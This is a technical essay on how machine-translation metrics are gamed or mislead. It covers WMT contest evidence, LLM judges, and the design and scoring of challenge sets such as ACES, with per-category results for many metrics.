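All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in both languages, but both judges scored Gemini higher. In Egyptian Arabic, each judge scored six systems above Shy-hunyuan-MT. It still came first overall because three of the five scores came from trained metrics and its lead on them was large. We would expect this split if someone had tuned the system against trained metrics, but the scores can't prove that anyone did. For Unbabel's system, the organisers could point to the shared metric as evidence.

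The exception was Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with little training data. The organisers didn't trust neural metrics for it and used only chrF++, which counts the short strings of characters and words that an output shares with the reference. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 systems, with an AutoRank of 11.5. This lower rank could mean that neural metrics overrated the system in other languages, but a small model may simply be bad at Bhojpuri.

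The organisers also used AutoRank to help choose which systems human judges would evaluate. They couldn't afford to have all 36 teams' systems judged, so they typically chose 18 per language pair. They first took the eight with the best AutoRank among the "constrained" systems, which must be open, have at most 20 billion parameters and use only public training data and models. They then filled the remaining places by AutoRank from all the other systems. For every system left out, AutoRank was the official final result. A team that tuned its system on the metrics could therefore take a place in the human evaluation from a team with better translations but worse scores.

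### The evidence from 2026

The organisers announced that in the next contest people would judge every system except broken outliers, and that they would no longer rank systems by automatic scores first (WMT, 2026). The closest equivalent to the earlier comparison comes from an entry that Kanojia and colleagues assembled using metric scores.

Ten of the WMT26 language pairs had no human reference, so Kanojia and colleagues set out to build substitutes. Seven models, using several different prompts, produced up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents in 16 language pairs. The first selection method ranked each document's translations by MetricX and by CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which the program mistook Indonesian for Malay.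 Most of the rest were real errors, fluent but useless as references. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, 51 of them in Russian. Another 63 that should have been in Belarusian were in other languages, mostly Ukrainian.

Applying MBR to the top three versions of each document cut the number of wrong-language choices from 154 to 87. MBR can still choose Russian when several candidates are in Russian, because each serves as a reference for the others and their agreement counts in their favour. Adding a penalty for the wrong language brought the number to zero. Most of the wrong-language choices were transcripts of speech. For these, the correction slightly raised MetricX's average predicted error, from 1.94 to 1.99, so a developer who relied only on MetricX would have removed the penalty.

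The version that Kanojia and colleagues entered in the contest chose translations by their MetricX scores, with the language penalty, and used xCOMET only to break near-ties. Human judges scored the entry within two points of the strongest systems on the 100-point scale where it had kept a translation from a leading general model, but 14 to 17 points below them where it had kept one from an open model specialised in translation, and 24 points below on spoken documents. The candidates always included translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so choosing by MetricX often meant rejecting what was probably a better translation. Kanojia and colleagues mention that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models on the same families of metrics, which would produce this pattern, but they didn't test this.

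They also found that a score can, less obviously, favour a system that wrote some of the references. They ranked the contest systems by chrF, a simpler form of chrF++, using their own selections as references. GPT-5.5, which had written 23 per cent of those references, came first on this score but only eighth with human judges.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Individual human ratings are noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the ten scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. But a contest ranking averages hundreds of ratings. The English test sets at WMT25 had more than 300 segments. With one rating per segment and independent errors of that size, a system's average would typically be off by about 0.9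 points (15.6/√300), and the difference between two systems by about 1.3. Noise could easily reverse the order of two close systems, but it is a poor explanation for a gap of 14 to 17 points.

The automatic scores are also noisy, so we should expect some regressional Goodhart, where the leading system drops somewhat under human evaluation even if nobody tuned it to the metrics. But noise would tend to favour different systems in different languages. Unbabel-Tower70B led in every language and Shy-hunyuan-MT in all but one, so any overrating of these two systems was systematic.

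Different test material can't explain much of the gap either, because the automatic and human rankings cover translations of the same test sets. But scoring conditions differed in ways unrelated to tuning. At WMT25, the source for spoken material was an automatic transcript containing errors. A system that used the audio to translate what the speaker said could lose points on the metrics for departing from the transcript. The metrics also scored each paragraph without the rest of the document, which may have raised the scores of systems that translated paragraph by paragraph. Kocmi and colleagues list both problems in the preliminary ranking, and either could explain part of the gap.

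In the 2026 entry, the loss came from the choice of translation, not from the specialised models ending up with harder documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, taking part as a separate system, scored 82.8 on one group of documents and 82.5 on the other, so the two groups were about equally difficult.

The remaining possibility, which fits the contests best, is that tuning produced real gains and the metrics exaggerated them. Unbabel's system was the best entry of its year, and Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best constrained system of the next, winning in 10 language pairs within that category. WMT recommended it to the 2026 entrants as a model to build on. The contests show that automatic metrics exaggerated the systems' lead, but neither contest included the same system before and after tuning, so we can't tell from them whether tuning improved the translations, left them alone or made some kinds of error more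 common.

### When optimising on a metric helped

Direct Quality Optimization, a method published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (WMT25), underwent a before-and-after test. It adapts a common technique that trains language models on pairs of outputs to make the better output of each pair more probable. People normally decide which output is better, but this method uses a reference-free metric instead. The translations improved on automatic metrics, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement.

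The gains also reached languages that the developers had left out of this training, which suggests that the languages draw on a shared ability. The developers attribute the gains to a mismatch between ordinary training data and the task. A system trained on existing translations learns to reproduce even the mediocre ones, and training on a quality score corrects for this.

One plausible reason a metric helped here but misled in the contests is that metrics are much better at recognising a bad translation than at choosing between good ones. Kanojia and colleagues found that the three metrics' scores correlated at between 0.79 and 0.87 over their whole pool of candidates, mostly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. They then compared the metrics with human judges' scores on only the translation of each paragraph that the judges at WMT25 had rated best. The correlation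 was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. (Correlations always shrink when all the items are good, so the ordering of the metrics matters more than the size of the correlations.) Tuning on such a metric can greatly improve a system that still makes many gross errors. Once those errors are rare, the remaining differences in score have little to do with quality, and further tuning mostly follows those differences.

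### What developers do now

*North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports that the older neural metrics xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. The model's developers instead used GPT-5.6 Sol to score meaning and fluency separately, and tested on texts that came out after they had finished the model.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested the metrics as rerankers. They used about 200 English texts each for Chinese and Russian, with eight translations of every text and the WMT25 judges' scores. Picking at random would find the judges' favourite 12.5 per cent of the time. In Chinese, the version of CometKiwi that agreed best with the judges found it 14.1 per cent of the time. Its Kendall correlation, which is 1 when every pair is ranked in the same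 order as the judges ranked it and 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.05 in Chinese and 0.09 in Russian. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better when asked to compare the translations two at a time, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.31, and found the favourite in 20 per cent of the Chinese cases and 36 per cent of the Russian ones.

For their own entry, Wu and colleagues had each of two models translate every document eight times, each time trying to improve on the last version, and had Gemini choose the best one. The case for producing candidates this way is weaker than the case for using Gemini as the judge, because it relies on an experiment that selected translations with CometKiwi and then measured the gain with MetricX and COMET, a metric closely related to CometKiwi.

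Results from the WMT26 metrics contest suggest that older neural metrics have lost ground even to chrF, a crude metric based on matching characters. The Hunyuan team's summary averages agreement with human judgement on single segments and on whole systems. On this average, chrF scored 0.746, COMET 0.736, xCOMET 0.681 and CometKiwi 0.575, while the best language-model judges scored about 0.83. A year earlier, the WMT organisers had described character matching as a poor guide to human judgement. Goodhart had noticed something similar about the measures of money that central banks targeted, but we can't be sure that tuning translation systems against the metrics caused the change here. The 2026 contest also used whole documents and added instructions about style and format, which the older neural metrics may just handle less well.

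The Hunyuan team replaced the older metrics with a language-model judge called TransRubric, which lists the errors in a translation by type before scoring it. That makes it possible to compare two generations of a model by error category, on 5,000 samples of real-world text:

| Error type | Hy-MT2, share of samples | Hy-MT3, share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |
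| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| Terminology | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Not following instructions | 16.5% | 9.8% |

The category breakdown is much more informative than a single average, and no category got worse. But all the figures come from one judging system, TransRubric, which the Hunyuan team built partly to guide the development of its models. A breakdown doesn't protect against tuning if the same system scores every category. When the team validated TransRubric against human ratings, it used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge. TransRubric scored 0.832, barely above the 0.830 of a contest entry that used the same model without it. The comparison of Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3 used two other models as judges.

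The team also reports scores from a second judge, GEMBA, which show a smaller improvement. On a set of difficult Chinese–English texts, the largest Hy-MT3 model gained 7.6 points over its predecessor by TransRubric and 1.0 by GEMBA. TransRubric generally spreads models further apart, but that explains only part of the difference, since the gap between the middle-sized and largest Hy-MT2 models was 8.2 points by TransRubric and 4.7 by GEMBA. Tuning towards TransRubric would produce this result, and so would a real reduction in errors that GEMBA tends to miss. Human ratings could help show which explanation is right, but those in the report cover only game translation and don't include Hy-MT2. In them, Hy-MT3 scored 89.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.7.

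## How is a challenge set with many error categories built and scored?

The comparison of Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3 by error type used one judging system both to identify errors and to count them. A challenge set avoids this problem because its builders know which error each item contains before any metric scores it. Which metric looks best can still depend on which errors they include, how they produce them and what they do when a metric gives two translations the same score.

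### From test suites to CheckList

Early translation programs relied on hand-written grammar rules, and around 1990 researchers began writing sets of short inputs, called test suites, to find out which constructions a program could handle. King and Falkedal (1990) discussed the advantages and pitfalls of test suites in *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*. According to Ahrenberg's summary in *A Challenge Set for English-Swedish Machine Translation*, they proposed one list of inputs to cover the grammar of the source language and another to cover the points where the source and target languages don't match. They also wanted builders to base their choice of inputs on real texts.

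King (1993), in *Evaluation of MT software and methods*, gives the example "John gives Mary a book", which tests whether a program can handle a verb with two objects and uses simple nouns so that nothing else is likely to go wrong. King considered test suites difficult and expensive to build, and therefore worth sharing. Balkan (1994), in *Test suites*, recommended test suites for diagnosing faults and collections of ordinary text for measuring overall performance. *Evaluation of MT Systems* (King, Wilks and colleagues, 1991), the report of a panel discussion, started from the assumption that no single evaluation method could suit every purpose.

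Test suites became less common when statistical systems replaced rule-based ones, and returned with neural systems, whose errors are harder to explain. When Isabelle and colleagues built their 108-sentence set in 2017, they used almost only words that appeared at least 100 times in their training data, so that failures would reflect problems with grammar rather than unfamiliar vocabulary. One such grammatical difficulty is that French swaps the names in "John misses Mary", which becomes "Mary manque à John". All three judges agreed on almost 90 per cent of the outputs.

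Agreement isn't always so high. Ahrenberg built a similar set of 202 sentences for Swedish and tried 20 of them on five Swedish speakers, who all agreed on only nine. One dispute was over using a Swedish verb that suggests laying something flat to describe putting a bottle on a table. Ahrenberg concluded that judges need detailed instructions, even for a yes-or-no question about a single point.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language software in general with a method called CheckList. Testers draw up a grid with a row for each capability, such as handling negation, and a column for each type of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple input with a known answer. For example, a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative should label "The food is not good" negative. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer,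 such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way, so adding a complaint should not make the program rate a review as more positive. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The grid seems to help people test capabilities they would otherwise overlook, though a count of bugs doesn't show how often users run into them.

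### Testing systems and testing metrics

With all these sets, the system produces an output, and a person or program decides whether it is right. In the test suite track at WMT (2025), for example, builders submitted source texts, the organisers mixed them with the contest's other texts, and the entrants translated everything.

A challenge set for metrics already contains pairs of translations, and its builders know which one in each pair is better. They check whether the metric scores the better one higher, so they need no human judges once the set exists. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, by Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, traces this contrastive format to the WMT metrics contest of 2021.

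Researchers can use the same pairs to test a translation system by checking which sentence in each pair it assigns a higher probability. Isabelle and colleagues preferred to judge the translations a system produces, because a system that ranks two given sentences wrongly may never make that error when it translates freely. This objection doesn't apply to metrics, because they are meant to score given sentences.

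### How Amrhein and colleagues built ACES

Each item in ACES has a source sentence, a human reference, a good translation and an incorrect translation. The good translation may contain mistakes, as long as it is better than the incorrect one. To test a reference-free metric, researchers leave out the reference.

The categories come from the accuracy branch of the Multidimensional Quality Metrics. Amrhein and colleagues added two more, for translations that contradict real-world knowledge and translations in the wrong language. They also included one fluency category, punctuation.

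| Category | Items | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 24,457 | "August" for "November" |
| Real-world knowledge | 2,948 | "cat" for "dog", when the good translation has "pet" |
| Wrong language | 2,000 | Catalan in place of Spanish |
| Punctuation | 1,673 | missing commas |
| Untranslated | 1,300 | an exact copy of the source sentence |
| Overtranslation (too specific) | 1,000 | "BMW" for "car" |
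| Undertranslation (too general) | 1,000 | "vehicle" for "car" |
| Addition | 999 | a phrase that is not in the source |
| Omission | 999 | a missing phrase |
| Do not translate | 100 | a German version of the song title "The Toxic Waltz" |

Mistranslation accounts for two-thirds of the items and covers many narrower phenomena, from pronouns to idioms. When a method produced more than 1,000 examples of one phenomenon, Amrhein and colleagues kept a random 1,000 so that testing a new metric would not take too long.

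To create omissions, a program dropped a random phrase from the source sentence and translated both the full and the shortened versions. A pair was kept only if deleting words from the full translation produced the shorter one. For example, one source sentence mentions "a cruise to interesting cities on the Danube", but the incorrect translation mentions only a cruise. For additions, the shortened versions serve as the source and reference, and the full translation is incorrect because it contains an extra phrase.

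Items about word senses use an ambiguous reference. For the German word *Brühe* (broth), the reference is "What does 'stock' mean?", and the good translation has "vegetable stock" where the incorrect one has "penny stock". A language model suggested the extra words, and Amrhein and colleagues checked them all by hand. They used the same bare question every time because a natural sentence might have revealed the meaning without the German.

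For over-specific words, a program picked a random noun in the reference and replaced it with a narrower term from WordNet, a database of English words and how their meanings relate. This altered reference became the incorrect translation, and a paraphrase of the original sentence became the good one. The incorrect translation matches the reference almost word for word, while the good translation may look quite different. The program always used the first meaning listed in WordNet, which was not necessarily the right one for the sentence. Even when the replacement fits, it may not be a clear error. In one published example, the reference calls Ted John's "son" and the incorrect translation calls him John's "male offspring", which is clumsy but hardly wrong.

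Wrong-language items use a collection of sentences that professionals translated into 200 languages. If the target language is Spanish, the good translation is a machine translation into Spanish and the incorrect one is the professional translation into Catalan. Amrhein and colleagues expected reference-free metrics to fail on these items. Such a metric may have no information about which language the user wanted, and the Catalan sentence may well be the better translation in every other respect.

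Programs made most of the items in ACES, including the omissions, additions, wrong dates, wrong numbers and wrong-language translations. People wrote or edited the items on idioms, song titles and word order, and most of those on real-world knowledge. They also collected some real errors from machine translations. The manual sets cover few languages because their coverage depended on which languages the researchers spoke. As a result, ACES has more items for errors that programs can easily produce, and more for German and French paired with English than for other language pairs.

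### Why the easy items stayed in

Amrhein and colleagues kept items that existing metrics already got right. Researchers can use these easy items to detect when a new version of a metric gets worse at something they considered solved. Keeping them also avoids the bias that comes from filtering a test set for difficulty.

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. If a builder makes a challenge set from only the 200 questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0 per cent on it and the second about 80 per cent, although they are equally able. Bowman (2022) warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that test sets built to defeat a particular model can make systems look weaker than they are, and that researchers keep citing these failures after better models appear.

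ACES is less open to the first criticism because its builders did not use any metric's results to decide which items to keep. They did choose some phenomena for their difficulty, such as conversions from feet to metres, which they thought the metrics of the time could not check. The warning about old results also applies to ACES, since its published scores come from metrics of 2022 and 2023.

### From pairs to a score

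A metric gets an item right if it scores the good translation strictly higher than the incorrect one. Everything else counts as incorrect, including a tie. The tau-like score for a group of items is

τ = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect)

The share of pairs that the metric gets right is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.6 means it gets 80 per cent right.

In one item, a German speaker complains about school and the reference is "I hated every bit of school!" The good translation has "loathed" in place of "hated", and the incorrect one has "loved". Both share the other five words with the reference, in the same positions. BLEU counts matching words and runs of words, so it gives both translations the same score, which is 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 if we treat the exclamation mark as a word. A tie counts as incorrect. If a metric got seven such items right, ranked one in the wrong order and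 tied on two, its τ would be (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4.

The character-matching metric chrF would get this item right by a small margin, mostly because "loathed" happens to contain all five letters of "hated". Choosing the better translation is therefore weak evidence that a metric has detected the error. To address this, Moghe and colleagues built SPAN-ACES, a version of the set with the wrong words marked in every incorrect translation. They used rules to mark 34,514 of the items, and people marked the rest. In a trial of the annotation guidelines, four annotators marked exactly the same words in 90 of 110 cases.

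Researchers can use these marks to check whether a metric that locates errors finds the right words. The best method that Moghe and colleagues tried had an F1 score of 26.9 out of 100. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the metric reports. This is a poor result even for a strict test, which gives no credit when a metric marks one word too many.

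### When a tie counts as a mistake

A metric that gives every translation the same score gets a τ of −1, the worst possible result, while one that assigns scores at random and never ties gets about 0. Neither metric's scores contain any information about quality, so the difference comes entirely from the rule about ties. The table shows how this rule affects four imaginary metrics on 100 pairs, and how their results change if ties count as zero instead.

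| Metric | Correct | Tied | Reversed | Tau-like score | Score if ties count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ties | 0 | 100 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random, no ties | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cautious judge | 40 | 55 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| Fine-grained metric | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The cautious judge reverses only 5 pairs, while the fine-grained metric reverses 40. But the tau-like score still ranks the cautious judge lower, even below random guessing.

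The penalty for ties matters for LLM judges, which tend to reuse a few round numbers. Moghe and colleagues tested GEMBA-DA, an early judge that prompts a GPT model for a whole number from 0 to 100. It gave only seven different scores across ACES. A judge that picked among seven scores at random, with equal probability, would tie on an average of one pair in seven, and its expected τ would be −1/7, or about −0.14. Uneven use of the scores makes ties more frequent. A judge that gave a random 70 per cent of translations a score of 95 would tie on at least 49 per cent of pairs. Real pairs often differ by a single word, so a judge is even more likely to score them the same.

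Without a reference translation, GEMBA-DA's τ for additions was −0.794, which means it scored the good translation higher in only about 10 per cent of pairs. Moghe and colleagues point out that its few distinct scores led to more ties, but they don't report how many, so we can't tell how often it scored the incorrect translation higher, which would be a more serious fault than a tie.

One argument for the penalty is that one translation in each ACES pair is always better, so a tie means the metric has missed a real difference and doesn't help a developer choose between the two. But the developer could toss a coin and be right half the time, so a tie is less harmful than a reversal. The penalty also rewards random guessing. If the cautious judge added a tiny random number to each score, about half of its 55 ties would become correct, and its expected τ would rise from −0.20 to 0.35 without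 any improvement in its judgement.

Moghe and colleagues also report a sensitivity measure in which a tie counts as zero. They put the metrics on a common scale by subtracting each metric's average score and dividing by its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its scores. They then average the difference between the good and the incorrect translation over all pairs. For omissions, GEMBA-MQM, a later judge, had a τ of 0.281, compared with 0.918 for CometKiwi, but its average difference was larger (1.13 compared with 0.62). We would expect this from a judge that often ties but separates translations widely when it detects an error. But the scaling can also inflate the result for a judge whose scores bunch together, because dividing by a small range makes every difference bigger.

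Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) propose a different solution in *Ties Matter*, for ordinary meta-evaluation, where human judges sometimes rate two translations as equal. Their measure gives a metric credit for each pair that it orders as the humans did and for each pair on which both the metric and the humans tie:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

Suppose humans tie on 30 of 100 pairs. A metric that never ties can reach an accuracy of at most 0.70. A metric that ties on 25 of those 30 and puts 55 of the other 70 in the right order reaches 0.80. Many neural metrics produce long decimals and almost never tie, so Deutsch and colleagues add a step called tie calibration. They treat any difference below a threshold as a tie and choose the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. This makes it fairer to compare such metrics with judges that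 use only a few distinct scores.

The new measure would not change the ranking of metrics on ACES. One translation in every ACES pair is better than the other, so a tie is always wrong, and the measure equals the share of pairs ranked correctly, (1 + τ)/2, which rises with τ. ACES would need new items to reward correct ties, such as pairs of correct paraphrases that should receive the same score.

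### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

Challenge items built with random nouns from WordNet don't reproduce the way translation systems make mistakes. A metric could fail on these items but detect real systems' errors, or the other way round.

Research on wrong numbers shows how much it matters how a challenge set is built. In the 2021 WMT metrics contest, most neural metrics had little trouble detecting wrong numbers. Each test pair contained a translation and a copy that differed only in a changed number. Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment still found wrong numbers in the translations COMET chose, perhaps because candidates from a real system also differ in wording, and those differences can outweigh a wrong digit.

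ACES therefore tests wrong numbers and names at three levels of difficulty. In one example, the reference says that Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna influenced an album, and the incorrect translations replace Madonna with "Garza". At the easiest level, the good and incorrect translations differ only in the name. At the middle level, the incorrect translation copies the reference except for the name, while the good translation differs slightly from the reference in wording. The hardest level uses the same incorrect translation, but the good one is a free paraphrase that begins "The record was influenced by Madonna". A metric that passes only the easiest level can detect a wrong name when nothing else changes, which isn't enough for choosing among real candidate translations.

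Amrhein and colleagues also included errors from real machine translations, such as one that gives a dinosaur "crumbs" instead of the claws in the German source. These items answer the objection that the errors are artificial, but there are few of them. Only 427 of the 24,457 mistranslation items come from hallucinations (words unrelated to the source) that people found in real output. An artificial item is still good evidence of a blind spot, because a metric that doesn't distinguish "loved" from "loathed" will miss that error whether it is artificial or real. It is much weaker evidence of how often the blind spot matters.

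### Items that make the reference misleading

On ACES as a whole, reference-free metrics did about as well as reference-based ones. Moghe and colleagues attribute this to the design of the set. In many items the reference is useless, as with the baker and the stock, or misleading, as with Garza. In ordinary use, a good translation is more likely than a bad one to resemble the reference, so references help more than they do on ACES.

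Some items put reference-free metrics at a disadvantage instead. For example, a metric that measures how similar the output is to the source will give a very high score to an incorrect translation that simply copies the source. The wrong-language items can be unfair to these metrics too. We have no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, so differences between the two groups' overall scores mostly reflect the mix of items. Comparing the groups within a category is more informative, if we know how the builders made the items.

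### Rare errors and small categories

If we average the categories equally, a rare type of error counts as much as a common one. Suppose a translation system makes 1,000 errors, of which 800 are mistranslations, 190 are omissions and 10 are translations in the wrong language, and two metrics detect them at different rates.

| Error category | Errors made | Metric A: pairs correct | Metric A: τ | Metric B: pairs correct | Metric B: τ |
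|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 800 | 90% | 0.80 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Omission | 190 | 80% | 0.60 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Wrong language | 10 | 20% | −0.60 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Equal average of categories | | | 0.27 | | 0.57 |
| Average weighted by errors made | | | 0.75 | | 0.41 |

Metric B scores much higher on the average that weights every category equally, but metric A would choose correctly for about 874 of the 1,000 errors and metric B for only about 703, so metric A is the better choice for evaluating this system.

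Weighting categories by frequency would not be enough, however, because optimisation can change the frequencies. An error that is rare in ordinary output can become common once a developer selects outputs with a metric that doesn't detect it, as wrong-language text did among the Kazakh translations that Kanojia and colleagues selected. A developer who plans to train or select with metric A therefore has good reason to worry about its −0.60 on wrong-language output, even if such output has been rare so far.

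An error's frequency also doesn't measure its harm, since a wrong dose in a medical text matters more than many missing commas. The ACES-Score combines the categories and weights them roughly by severity, but Moghe and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from it alone. They recommend looking at the score for each category and deciding which errors matter for the task.

Some category scores are also much less certain than others. If a metric gets 90 per cent of 1,000 pairs right, its τ has a margin of error of about ±0.04 at the 95 per cent confidence level. With only 100 pairs, as in the song-title category, the margin is about ±0.12, so a small lead may be due to chance. These margins assume independent items, but ACES often reuses a sentence or a pattern, so the real margins are probably wider.

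### Leaks and the rules for 2026

A challenge set loses value when its items end up in training data. Amrhein and colleagues used datasets from outside the WMT contests to avoid data that neural metrics had already trained on. This precaution does little for large language models, which train on much of the public web. Moghe and colleagues raise this concern about ACES, which draws on several well-known academic datasets. They also warn that developers might game the ACES-Score by focusing on the categories with the largest weights.

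According to Ahrenberg, the builders of a German–English test suite with some 5,000 segments kept it secret to "prevent overfitting or cheating". But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding doubtful items such as the "male offspring" one.

For its 2026 metrics contest, WMT asked for new challenge sets and ran the task in three rounds. In the breaking round, builders of challenge sets, called breakers, had until 16 July to submit items they expected current metrics to get wrong. The organisers then added these items to the contest's main test data, and metric developers scored everything together. Developers could skip any unofficial language pairs that their metrics didn't support. In the last round, the breakers received all the scores for their items and analysed them.

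New items are much less likely to be in a metric's training data. The set becomes less useful as a secret test once its builders publish it, so the contest needs a steady supply of new ones. Asking for items that current metrics get wrong also brings back the problem Bowman described, because a set full of expected failures shows where metrics fail but not how good they are overall.

Sharing a set with many teams can cause errors too. Moghe and colleagues found that 2,659 ACES items, about 7 per cent, produced different results in the 2022 and 2023 contests even for metrics that had not changed. They suspect that the organisers processed the texts differently in the two years, particularly the double quotation marks. CometKiwi's τ for untranslated text was 0.230 in 2022 and −0.105 in 2023. In the 2026 rules, the organisers specify an exact file format and promise not to reorder the segments.

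The format is more flexible than that of ACES. An item can have several references or none, and one or more translations, as long as the numbers are the same throughout a file. Each participant can submit up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Breakers can submit items for any of the contest's three tasks: finding and marking errors, predicting quality scores, and recognising translations that contain no errors. They can use items for the last task to check whether a metric reports errors in a perfect translation, which a pair with one incorrect translation can't show on its own.

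## Does any metric win every category?

In 2022 the metric with the highest total on ACES didn't lead any of the ten categories. Moghe and colleagues report results for 24 metrics from that year's WMT contest, and seven of them led at least one category. There was no clear winner among the 33 metrics in 2023 either. Language-model judges have since moved ahead of the older metrics in overall agreement with people, but a metric can lead overall and still miss particular kinds of error.

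### Ten categories and seven leaders

The table shows the best tau-like score in each category in 2022, next to the scores of three individual metrics. The character-matching metric chrF was one of the organisers' baselines. KG-BERTScore, which is reference-free like CometKiwi, combines a measure of similarity in meaning with a check on whether the names in the source and the translation match.

| Category | Best metric | Best score | chrF | CometKiwi | KG-BERTScore |
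|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | BERTScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.361 | 0.790 |
| Omission | UniTE-src | 0.930 | 0.784 | 0.830 | 0.812 |
| Mistranslation | CometKiwi | 0.631 | 0.162 | 0.631 | 0.489 |
| Untranslated | chrF | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.230 | −0.456 |
| Do not translate | BERTScore and chrF | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.780 | 0.760 |
| Overtranslation | MetricX XXL (MQM) | 0.752 | −0.696 | 0.738 | 0.654 |
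| Undertranslation | MetricX XL (MQM) | 0.602 | −0.592 | 0.574 | 0.528 |
| Real-world knowledge | MetricX XL (DA) | 0.740 | −0.294 | 0.582 | 0.487 |
| Wrong language | chrF | 0.691 | 0.691 | −0.359 | 0.306 |
| Punctuation | BERTScore | 0.849 | 0.743 | 0.490 | 0.255 |
| ACES-Score | KG-BERTScore | 17.5 | 3.7 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

BERTScore compares the output with the reference using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. UniTE-src is a trained metric that uses only the source and the output. The contest included four versions of MetricX, which combine two model sizes (XL and XXL) with two sets of training data. The DA versions were trained on direct assessments, in which people rate a translation's overall quality. The MQM versions were trained on both these ratings and annotations of individual errors.

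chrF leads or shares the lead in three categories, so a developer who tested only those would think it the best metric available. On overtranslation, however, it gets just 15 per cent of the pairs right. Moghe and colleagues expected this, because the incorrect translation in these items is almost a copy of the reference. UniTE-src has an equally uneven profile. It is the best of the 24 metrics at detecting omissions and the worst at detecting untranslated text, where its score is −0.615.

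KG-BERTScore has the highest total because it does fairly well in the categories with the largest weights. The ACES-Score multiplies addition, omission, mistranslation, overtranslation and undertranslation by 5, punctuation by 0.1 and the other four by 1, so the maximum is 29.1. KG-BERTScore comes second on addition. It comes second to last on untranslated text, with 27 per cent of pairs right, but that category has a small weight, so this lowers its total only slightly. A metric that matched the leader in every category would score 22.2, well above KG-BERTScore's 17.5.

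Some leads in the table are small enough to be due to chance. MetricX XXL beats CometKiwi on overtranslation by about 7 pairs in 1,000, and chrF beats BERTScore on untranslated text by about 9 in 1,300. With a new sample of items, the number of leaders might be six or eight. The differences that rule out an overall winner are much larger. Each of the 24 metrics is at least 0.48 behind the leader in at least one category, so it gets at least 24 fewer pairs right in every 100 there.

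The XL version of MetricX trained only on direct assessments came closest to doing well in every category. Its total of 17.2 was the second highest, and it was one of only four metrics to get more than half the pairs right in every category. Its weakest result relative to the leader was on addition, where it scored 0.395 and BERTScore scored 0.880.

The version of the same size that also learned from error annotations did much better on undertranslation, scoring 0.602 instead of 0.376. But it did much worse on addition (−0.281 instead of 0.395) and wrong language (−0.126 instead of 0.521). The two XXL versions differ in the same directions on all three categories, so the training data probably caused the differences. The annotations seem to have made the metric more sensitive to some errors and less sensitive to others.

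### The 2023 results

Amrhein and colleagues ran ACES again on the metrics from the 2023 contest, and this time nine metrics led or tied for the lead in at least one category. BERTScore again did best on addition and punctuation, and chrF on untranslated text. The new leaders were a reference-free version of MetricX on mistranslation (0.721) and eBLEU, a variant of BLEU, on wrong language (0.771). CometKiwi and KG-BERTScore had almost the same total, 17.95 and 17.91, but CometKiwi led only on omission and KG-BERTScore again led no category.

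The new leader on mistranslation was also the worst of all 33 metrics on wrong language. It scored −0.712, meaning it got about 14 per cent of pairs right, far below the organisers' random baseline. Its lack of a reference translation can't be the whole explanation, because a reference-based version from the same family scored −0.629.

The metrics' profiles were more uneven in 2023 than in 2022. Every metric was at least 0.60 behind the leader in some category. Only two baselines, BLEURT and the 2022 version of COMET, got more than half the pairs right in all ten categories.

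Amrhein and colleagues also compared new versions of metrics with the previous year's. Some had improved overall and others had got worse, and even the improved ones did worse in some categories. The inconsistencies between the two years' scores make the exact size of these changes uncertain, but comparisons within 2023 avoid this problem. That year CometKiwi's developers entered two versions that keep its design but use larger language models.

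| Category | CometKiwi | CometKiwi-XL | CometKiwi-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.536 | 0.239 | 0.361 |
| Omission | 0.918 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| Mistranslation | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.653 |
| Untranslated | −0.105 | 0.239 | 0.414 |
| Do not translate | 0.520 | 0.440 | 0.320 |
| Overtranslation | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.774 |
| Undertranslation | 0.604 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| Real-world knowledge | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.683 |
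| Wrong language | −0.307 | −0.380 | −0.537 |
| Punctuation | 0.765 | 0.630 | 0.503 |
| ACES-Score | 17.95 | 15.99 | 16.81 |

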